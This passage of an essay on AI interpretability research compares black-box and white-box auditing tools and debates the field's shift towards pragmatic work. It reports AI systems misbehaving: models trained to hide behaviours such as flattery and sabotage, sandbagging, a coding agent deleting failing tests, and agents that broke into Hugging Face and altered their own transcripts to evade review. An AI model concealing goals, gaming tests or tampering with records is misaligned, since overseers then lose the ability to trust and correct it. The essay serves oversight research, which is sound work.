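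On ordinary questions, where the model had to use its secret, white-box techniques improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, the researchers extracted the same kind of information from the original models, which hadn't learned any secret. This didn't help the auditor except with the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. In the other settings, the improvement therefore came from the secret the models had learned.

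White-box techniques did very well on the secret word task in the paper's first draft. Cywiński and colleagues later realised that they had trained the models for this task almost entirely on conversations about the secret. This had biased the models' activations towards it in general and made white-box techniques "unrealistically effective". In the revised version, they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated conversation. Nearly every method, white-box or black-box, then did poorly when the auditor asked for the word directly.

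A reader of only the first draft could reasonably have concluded that white-box methods were better for this kind of secret. The mistake was hard to see from the scores, and it was corrected by changing the training data rather than by improving a technique. Cywiński and colleagues also concede that a person or a capable model might have extracted the secrets in a longer conversation, which their one-exchange format didn't allow.

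### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench is the largest of these comparisons. For it, Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and half on documents that described it.

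The models then needed training in secrecy. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on demonstrations confessed on about 9%. One form of secrecy training showed the models examples of replies that revealed nothing. A stricter form also penalised confessions, and reduced both rates to 2% or less.

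The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always converse with the target, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses described the behaviour. It made 16 attempts for each combination of target model and tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Kind | Share of investigations won |
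|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Completing raw text, with a helper model writing the inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's turn, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

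The other white-box tools were a second kind of steering, a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle and the logit lens, which shows what words a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The activation oracle and the second kind of steering did best of these four, but none came close to the top three.

The three best-performing techniques were black-box, but they did no better than plain conversation until Sheshadri and colleagues added a helper model that wrote many varied inputs and ran them all. Averaged over the four kinds of training, the five white-box tools did about as well as plain conversation. Honesty steering pulled that average down by making models admit to faults they didn't have, so the other four must have averaged about 3 points better than conversation. On these figures, the helper mattered more than whether a tool was white-box or black-box. This comparison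 is also imperfect, because the white-box tools had received their own filtering and tuning.

Text completion with a helper also owed its lead to the fact that half the models had learned their behaviour from documents. It found 87% of the behaviours in the document-trained models with milder secrecy training and 83% in those with stricter training. Its overall figure was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when asked to continue a document, so the tool worked partly by recovering training data, as the sparse autoencoder did in the 2025 game.

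The effect of white-box tools also depended on how the model was trained. On document-trained models with the milder secrecy training, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on demonstration-trained models with that same secrecy training, and with the stricter kind, the agent's success rate was 3 to 4 points lower than with conversation alone. On the hardest group, demonstration-trained models with the stricter secrecy training, no tool of any kind beat conversation alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

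The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. Plain conversation exposed this in 1 run of 16, the sparse autoencoder in 8, the activation oracle in 14, and prefilling or text completion with a helper in 15. This is the paper's main example of a sparse autoencoder helping, though the model was one of 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. When that model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it kept inventing users from Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from this in 14 or 15 runs of 16.

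### Probes built on sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have lost to simpler white-box methods too. Google DeepMind's team tested whether they make better probes and found that they mostly don't. The team had expected a probe restricted to a few features that people can understand to hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of text, because an ordinary probe can use every number in an activation and so may rely on an accidental pattern in its training data. The team also got poor results from using sparse autoencoders to remove specific knowledge from a model.

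Other researchers found a partial exception, in which sparse autoencoders seemed to make better detectors of personal information, though they still did worse on English-only text. In the experiments on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than directions from pairs of prompts. The team has since given this research lower priority.

These results count against the assumption that a method is more reliable because its parts are easier to interpret. They don't show whether access to a model's internals is useful, because both methods in these tests use activations.

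Google DeepMind's team still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, and cites extracting a hidden goal as one example. Two tests of discovery, where these tools should do best, now make that example look weaker. The 2026 experiment on the same hidden motive found no reliable benefit from a sparse autoencoder that wasn't trained on the relevant documents, and AuditBench found little benefit on any type of model.

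### What a fair comparison would need

Running more of Anthropic's agents and pooling their results raised their win rate from 13% to 42%, a bigger improvement than most tools produced in AuditBench. A comparison of tools therefore has to give each one the same budget, which must also cover building the tool. Training a natural language autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, or about 576 chip-hours, not counting preliminary training. That expense might be trivial for a company auditing its most important model but prohibitive for a small outside group.

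The choice of method depends on access as much as cost, so an outside tester and the model's developer could run the same comparison and sensibly choose different methods. Cywiński and colleagues note that outside auditors generally get only black-box access to models before release, and that access may not include the techniques that performed best. Prefilling and writing the user's turn both require a developer to let customers write parts of the conversation that they normally can't, and recent Claude models don't support prefilling.

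White-box tools also need the hidden property to be active when someone records the activations. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracle worked from 50 generic prompts, whereas the helper model could write inputs based on a hint from the agent. If a model is biased only about particular laws, its activations may not represent those laws when it is asked to describe itself. An obvious next experiment would be to give the white-box tools activations from the helper's inputs.

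The choice of hidden property can favour one kind of method over the other. AuditBench defines its behaviours by what a model writes or withholds, so in principle they all show in text once someone finds the right situation. Flattery, for example, shows in nearly every reply. Jordan Taylor and colleagues instead used models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Black-box access wasn't enough to identify these models, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, which isn't surprising because a model that hides an ability can write just what a less able model would write. The choice of property may also put verbalisers at a disadvantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model might be unable to put the trigger for a hidden behaviour into words, even though other white-box techniques could detect it.

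Most of these contests don't measure false alarms properly, because every model in them has a hidden problem to find. When investigators get ten guesses and no model is benign, a tool that makes them suspicious of everything only wastes their time. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, included two benign models alongside three that they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model. The study used only five models, and the saboteurs hadn't learned to conceal themselves, but its design tests whether an audit can distinguish saboteurs from benign models, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to release a model.

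### Which results are likely to carry over

The most consistent finding is that the investigators often made poor use of their tools and evidence. In the 2025 game, AI agents fixated on early hypotheses, and in the 2026 version, they searched the wrong part of the training data. In two-thirds of the AuditBench runs that offered plain text completion, agents never used it. When a sparse autoencoder produced features about the input and output formats of programming competitions from a model that cheated on programming tests, the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles. Agents also misread black-box evidence. When Petri's reports described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agents mistook this for flattery. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between the evidence and how agents use it may narrow as agents improve. If it does, the ranking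 could change again, because some of the tools that did badly had already produced the right evidence.

Talking to the model also seems to be a strong baseline, which many more elaborate tools of both kinds fail to beat. Text completion's lead is much less likely to carry over, since it comes from models that learned about themselves by reading documents. The same goes for document search and for any white-box result on a narrowly trained model. Julian Minder and colleagues gave an agent a comparison of a model's activations before and after narrow training, and it identified the subject of the training much more accurately than agents that only prompted the model. Access to internals gave the agent a real advantage, but narrow training leaves unusually clear traces, and a problem that arose gradually throughout a model's training might not.

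Nobody knows how well any of these models represents one whose fault wasn't introduced deliberately. Sheshadri and colleagues say they can't tell which of their four kinds of training produces the closest match, and recommend testing tools on all of them. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models from the easiest kind of training and 22.2% on those from the hardest.

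## Whether dropping the boundary clarifies the field or gives up what was distinctive

A contest between tools can show which one did better on a task, but it can't settle whether a field should define itself by its tools. Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks it shouldn't. The case for dropping the old boundary comes down to this argument:

1. Interpretability research exists to make AI systems safe and understood.
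2. Its methods are only means to that end.
3. Black-box methods sometimes serve that end better than work on internals does.
4. So a boundary drawn by method sends effort to the wrong places.

The team's study of Gemini and the shutdown script shows why they find this convincing. White-box methods took a lot of resources to apply to a model that large, and the less demanding black-box methods were enough. Someone who had ruled out black-box methods on the grounds that they aren't interpretability would have worked much harder and might have reached a worse answer.

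Critics have attacked all three premises. But the conclusion is only about how researchers spend their time, so a reader can accept it and still care whether a finding came from a model's activations or from text the model wrote.

### The case for basic science

Safety and understanding can be achieved separately, but the argument treats them as one goal. Sharkey and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability serves "concrete scientific and engineering goals", and they hope it will help explain the nature of intelligence and give more assurance about AI systems. A researcher who mainly wants to know how intelligence works has no reason to drop a project because an easier method has solved the safety problem the project was meant to address.

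Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the team's reasoning even as a way of pursuing safety. He commented on its post that when people choose projects by impact or comparative advantage, they are steered away from important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before inventing the theory, and considering only plans that would work within ten years.

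A research manager can't tell from Newton and Darwin how often following curiosity works, because they are famous for having succeeded, while people who followed their curiosity for decades and found nothing are mostly forgotten. Another commenter asked whether curiosity hadn't also driven AI progress, and so helped create the danger. Ngo replied that AI researchers had originally tried to understand cognition, but that deep learning put this on hold in favour of results that were easier to measure. He admitted that it is easy to fit a story like this to history afterwards.

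Ngo also complained that much AI safety research is now meant only to reduce risk at the margin, not to solve the problem. He was mainly criticizing other parts of the field, and he called pragmatic interpretability "significantly more principled" than those. Someone replied that the vast majority of progress in the world is marginal, so anyone who thinks marginal work can succeed should generally prefer it.

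In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Leo Gao defended the older goal of fully understanding networks. Future AI may differ a lot from today's models, and he argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working if researchers understand why it works. Google DeepMind's team expects the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models. It concedes that foundational science is more attractive to people who expect very different systems, but points out that much existing mechanistic interpretability wouldn't transfer well to those systems either, and that it is hard to know in advance what would.

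The team's main reply to the case for basic science is that it expects the field to do more curiosity-driven work than its value justifies, because many researchers find that kind of work the most appealing. It accepts that undirected exploration might produce the most important insights, and that some fraction of the field should do it. The two-week limit also needn't stop anyone from working on a hard problem, since a researcher whose approach fails after two weeks can try another approach to the same problem.

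This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on whether the field was doing too much basic science in December 2025, which nobody has measured. The team doesn't estimate how much there was or how much would be ideal. The argument for the next researcher to move away from basic science also weakens as more researchers do so. Even if there was too much then, there may not be now, since Google DeepMind's team and Anthropic's have both moved towards work that could be useful sooner.

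*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the most striking recent support for Ngo's side. It revisits a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had taken such neurons as evidence that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron when they have too few neurons, which is the usual reason for using sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata spent a few seconds asking what the images had in common and concluded that the neuron detects a V shape.

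He attributes most of InceptionV1's other confusing neurons to flaws in its design and to weak tools for studying it. Researchers originally found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He finds that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret in a network with a better design but the same size and training data. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. If this is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons directly, and each neuron they explain makes its neighbours easier to explain.

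No proxy task led Cammarata to look at the cat picture again, so this is the kind of discovery Ngo had in mind. It is less clear how much the discovery changes. Cammarata himself calls the essay a working hypothesis. *I Can See Everything*, a newsletter commentary, judges the essay solid but in some ways overstated, and warns that it doesn't show a like-for-like rise in interpretable neurons from 1.7% to 90%. One person the commentary quotes lists Gao among the interpretability researchers who thought the essay was merely "fine". Even if we knew what each neuron responds to, explaining why a model changed its plan halfway through a long trace would still take a lot of work.

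Ngo fears that the team is giving up too soon, but Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the old programme was a mistake from the start. He thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, then wrote that the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because he was sceptical of it, and he blames its long dominance partly on a culture of "genius worship".

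Hendrycks has so far been right that complete reverse-engineering would disappoint. But the programme also produced methods that are useful without it, such as the steering that helped to rescue the safety evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5. His criticism applies more to how the field judged its progress than to its decision to look inside models. Google DeepMind's team says much the same about its year of work on sparse autoencoders, which it thinks it would have cut back sooner if it had tested them on tasks from the start.

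### Two scoreboards

If methods matter only as means to an end, researchers should compare a tool that reads activations with the simplest prompt that does the same job. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post by the blogger Yogesh, argues that this comparison slowly removes understanding from the field. Yogesh imagines two scoreboards, one for whether researchers learned something about how a model represents, computes or generalises, and another for whether a chosen number, such as the rate of deception, improved.

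A project can improve a metric without improving understanding, or the reverse. In principle pragmatic interpretability judges projects on both, but Yogesh expects the metric to displace understanding, because an improved metric is easy to show and improved understanding is not. Work on internals is also at a disadvantage because it has overhead that competing black-box methods don't. The projects that survive will be those that beat the black-box baseline, whether or not anyone learned anything from them. A team in this position improves the metric more slowly than a team that uses brute force, and it can't do proper science either, because projects continue or end based on the metric.

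Suppose a coding agent deletes tests that its program fails. One team tries 200 prompts and finds one that stops the deletions. Another works out that the agent deletes tests because it treats "every test must pass" as its top priority. Both teams reduce deletions to zero, and the first finishes sooner. If the score is the number of deletions, the second team gets no credit for its explanation.

Google DeepMind's team replies that a task can test understanding. The second team could predict what the agent will do in a case neither team has tried. For example, it could predict that the agent will start deleting again if the rule comes back as "no test may fail". The first team would have little basis for a prediction, so a contest that scored such predictions would reward having the explanation.

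This answers Yogesh in principle. The team goes further and separates projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute an understanding of some phenomenon. It says comparison with baselines is crucial for methods, while projects aimed at understanding mostly need to make non-trivial predictions that turn out to be true. A finding about a model therefore doesn't need to outperform prompting.

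But the team also thinks most of the field's safety-relevant contributions are methods. Today's models are far from the future systems it worries about, so findings about a particular model are useful mostly as evidence that the method behind them works. The team values a project it supervised, on how models recognise familiar names, more for showing that sparse autoencoders can discover things than for what the project revealed about hallucination. If most projects contribute methods, most will be compared with simple baselines, as Yogesh predicted, and few will be judged mainly by the separate score for understanding.

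The field would not necessarily do better without tasks, because a bad measure of understanding can waste as much time as a measure that ignores understanding. How accurately sparse autoencoders reproduced activations had seemed to measure understanding, since a perfect score would have meant a complete and readable description of what the model represented. In practice, nobody knew how to interpret a somewhat smaller error.

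Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder. On this view, it fails to provide understanding because nobody can trace a description back to part of an activation, and it might also fail as a safety tool because the description may be false. Activation oracles raise the same concern.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues openly acknowledge these limitations. But Yogesh takes each description as a final result, while the researchers treat it as a lead. They checked their case studies with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. By following one lead, about Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, they found faulty training data. They understood more as a result, even though the verbaliser itself remains a black box. Yogesh's criticism would apply much more strongly to a verbaliser used as an alarm without such checks.

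Yogesh concludes that researchers should commit, at least to some extent, either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic has found a middle way by using tasks only as a final check. Its researchers try features, probes, steering and prefilled replies until they think they know what is going on, and then often turn the finding into a practical task.

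The score comes at the end, so it can expose a false explanation without restricting which questions researchers ask. This is a good answer to Yogesh for a group with the resources to do it. But it doesn't stop a weak project from running for months, which is why Google DeepMind set deadlines.

### Evidence that the model didn't write

The strongest critics accept that black-box methods sometimes do better, but they object to what people might infer from this. A method that does worse on average can still be worth having if it succeeds where the others fail.

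Christopher Potts, who studies interpretability at Stanford, made a version of this case in July 2026 after attending a workshop on monitoring reasoning traces. He considers traces a useful safety tool at present, but a model could carry out a harmful computation without the trace showing it. The model could finish the computation before it starts writing, or do it while writing in words that don't reveal it. Potts thinks closer analysis of the text might help if the computation happens during the writing, but if it happens beforehand, someone has to examine the model's internal states.

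Some people at the workshop wanted to train models to put all their computation into words, and a few favoured banning designs that let a model reason at length without writing anything down. Potts reports that nobody expected to achieve this completely. A model already does rich computation when it reads the input, and it does more each time it writes a token. Developers might be able to train models not to write deceptive traces, but outsiders could rely on this only if they trusted the developer's aims. Potts therefore sees no alternative to building better tools for studying internal states. He admits that people would expect an interpretability researcher to reach this conclusion, and that he has little confidence in the existing tools.

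Everything a model computes passes through its internals, so they must contain any motive that a reasoning trace leaves out. The weak point in his argument is that people may be unable to find the motive there. A trace they can read may be more useful than the internals, even if it is incomplete.

Potts proposed a test of his own scepticism just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He bet that the agents' traces would contain a detailed record of what they did, and wrote that if they didn't, the field would have to radically rethink trace monitoring. He seems to have been right. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's later report as saying that its current trace monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running.

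But the investigation shows the risk of relying on one kind of evidence. By Henry's account, the outside investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and their report never mentions activations. Agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts. The investigators found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out that they had missed better alterations. They could reconstruct much of what happened from the written record, but had nothing to check it against that the agents hadn't written.

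Adding a weaker detector can help more than adding a stronger one. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1,000 runs, and a company's trace monitor misses 200 of them. The company can add either a second trace monitor or a probe on the agent's activations.

| Detector to add | Bad runs it misses alone | Of the 200 the first monitor missed, how many it also misses | Bad runs the pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|
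| Second trace monitor | 150 | 140 | 140 |
| Probe on activations | 400 | 80 | 80 |

The probe is much worse alone. But its failures are independent of the first monitor's, so it misses 40% of those 200 runs, the same share as in the other runs. The second trace monitor misses 70% of them, because in those runs the agent wrote nothing incriminating. Adding a detector also adds false alarms. If each flags 1% of the harmless runs, the pair will flag between 1% and 2%.

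These numbers are invented, and real failures may overlap more. A probe trained on transcripts that people labelled by reading them may learn to recognise only the misconduct that readers can already spot. The overlap needs to be measured, and ranking tools by their separate scores doesn't do that. AuditBench came closer by adding tools to ordinary conversation, but it mostly added one at a time, so it couldn't show what a white-box tool would contribute to an investigator who already had the best black-box one.

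Comparing evidence from reasoning traces and activations is also valuable when the two agree. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning traces. Covert misconduct became more common when they removed signs that the model suspected a test, and less common when they added such signs. Anthropic had tested much the same question on Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting test awareness from its activations, and also found more misconduct. Edited text may not sound like the model's own, while steering may disturb more than test awareness. Because the two methods can go wrong in different ways, their agreement is more convincing than a repeat of either experiment would have been, even though the models were different.

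Google DeepMind's team doesn't dispute any of this. It lists "decorrelated evidence", or evidence unlikely to be wrong in the same cases as other evidence, among the comparative advantages of interpretability. Nanda likewise says that steering a model not to think it is being tested has different strengths and weaknesses from other methods. So the team has its own reason to keep track of which findings came from internals, even though it no longer uses internals to define its scope.

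### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team reported a similar shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on 3 December, Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding how networks work by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic science on how models think and generalise.

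One reason Lindsey gives is that AI systems have misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Somebody has to investigate these incidents, find the root causes and explain them to the public. Investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which features of the situation drove its decision. He considers these natural questions for interpretability, though investigators can often answer the second by changing a prompt.

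Lindsey also gives the decline of trace monitorability as a reason for the shift. He cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and the decline that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. He worries that black-box methods will catch fewer problems as more of a model's thinking goes unwritten, so he thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

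Both teams now choose their work by what it does for safety. Google DeepMind's team concluded that it should use whatever works, which in late 2025 was often the reasoning trace. Anthropic's team concluded that it should do more work on internals, because the trace may stop working. The two positions are compatible, since the best method depends on the models, and the models had changed in the meantime. But Lindsey's reason depends on the distinction between what a model writes and what it computes, so a team that sets its aims by task can still need that distinction to decide what to do next.

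The statement is weaker as evidence that white-box monitors are ready. Worse traces would make an alternative more desirable without making any particular one accurate. Lindsey's team also specialises in internals and, like Potts, could be expected to favour them. Lindsey includes "evaluating" in the list of urgent work, which suggests that he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

### The research goal

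People who regret the loss of the old boundary may worry about losing a research goal, a kind of evidence, or a name that lets outsiders know what researchers checked. The field could lose one of these and keep the others.

Complete understanding has become a less common goal. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an outsider's guide to the field, says that by 2024 and 2025 different teams were mapping the same model and reporting different results. It says researchers then lost hope in any single technique, even one that was "actually understanding things". Google DeepMind and Anthropic both focus mostly on nearer-term work, so fewer people at the leading companies are trying to explain a whole network.

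The goal of reverse-engineering lost support because progress was slow and the teams thought time was short, not because the definition of interpretability changed. A team could require interpretability to use internals and still spend all its time on misuse probes, which meet that requirement without explaining anything. It could also count trace reading as interpretability while devoting itself to reverse-engineering, as anyone at Goodfire is free to do. If Cammarata's results hold up, the goal could regain support without any change in the definition.

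The loss is therefore a change in what researchers bet on. Any single team can defend that change, but the danger is that every team makes it. Google DeepMind's team says some of the field should keep pursuing basic science, yet it advises individual researchers to move away from it and doesn't say at what point they should stop.

### The kind of evidence

Losing evidence from internals would do more harm. This evidence is distinctive because the model under study didn't write it, which matters most when the model has a reason to mislead readers. Broadening the definition of interpretability doesn't destroy that evidence, and a pragmatic team may want more of it, as Anthropic's statement shows.

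The threat comes from how teams choose projects, and Yogesh's argument about this deserves more attention than it gets in the reply about testing understanding. While traces are easy to read, a simple trace monitor will often outperform a probe or a verbaliser, so a team that chooses projects by these scores will put less work into white-box tools. If traces then become less informative, the team will need the tools it neglected. Having those tools ready is a form of insurance, and tests on models whose traces are still informative won't measure its value.

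Task-driven researchers could correct for this without giving up tasks. They could withhold the trace from everyone in a contest, or use models that can do the work without writing one, and see which tools still find the problem. A white-box tool that wins under those conditions would be worth keeping even if it loses today's contests. Google DeepMind tests whether a proxy is good by asking whether success on it should change a researcher's mind about the long-term goal. That test already supports this approach, because the lab's long-term goals concern future models.

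### The name

Whether a method is called interpretability matters little to researchers, who read each other's methods. Google DeepMind's team says that semantics are unimportant, and it is right when it comes to choosing its own projects. The label matters more to customers, journalists and legislators, who may learn only that a company used interpretability and found nothing alarming.

She is likely to assume that someone looked inside the model. The outsider's guide introduces mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind". *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025 (2025)* lists pragmatic interpretability under white-box safety, and its summary gives steering and probing as example tools but doesn't mention reading traces. She may also assume that looking inside gives a stronger guarantee than testing. Amodei encouraged that hope when he wrote that developers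 can find jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) only by trial and error, whereas looking inside models might let them block all jailbreaks systematically. He also wrote that businesses avoid using AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour.

Reading traces can't set such limits, because a trace shows only what the model wrote on one occasion. If a company reads 10,000 traces and reports that interpretability found no sign of deception, a customer with Amodei's hopes in mind will take this as a claim about the model's internals. She would be badly misled, even though the report was true by the broader definition.

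The old boundary gave less protection than its defenders might think. No current white-box method can set limits on a model's behaviour either, and even a probe nobody understood met the old requirement of access to internals. Anthropic tells the public that it can now understand models' inner workings "in plain language", and that this makes dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Its researchers add in their papers that these plain-language descriptions may include things that aren't in the activations. Someone who read only the public summary would know that researchers had examined the model's internals, but not how far to trust their findings.

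A company can also avoid the problem by saying what it did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes three approaches: fixed tests for known problems, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. All three study behaviour, and OpenAI lists the limitations of each. It says, for instance, that a fixed test may misjudge how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use if the model recognises the test. Readers would not think that OpenAI had examined the model's activations, even if it had called the work interpretability.

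Losing the name therefore harms the people least able to notice the loss. It is also the easiest of the three losses to repair, since a company always knows whether its staff read reasoning traces or activations and can say which in one sentence.
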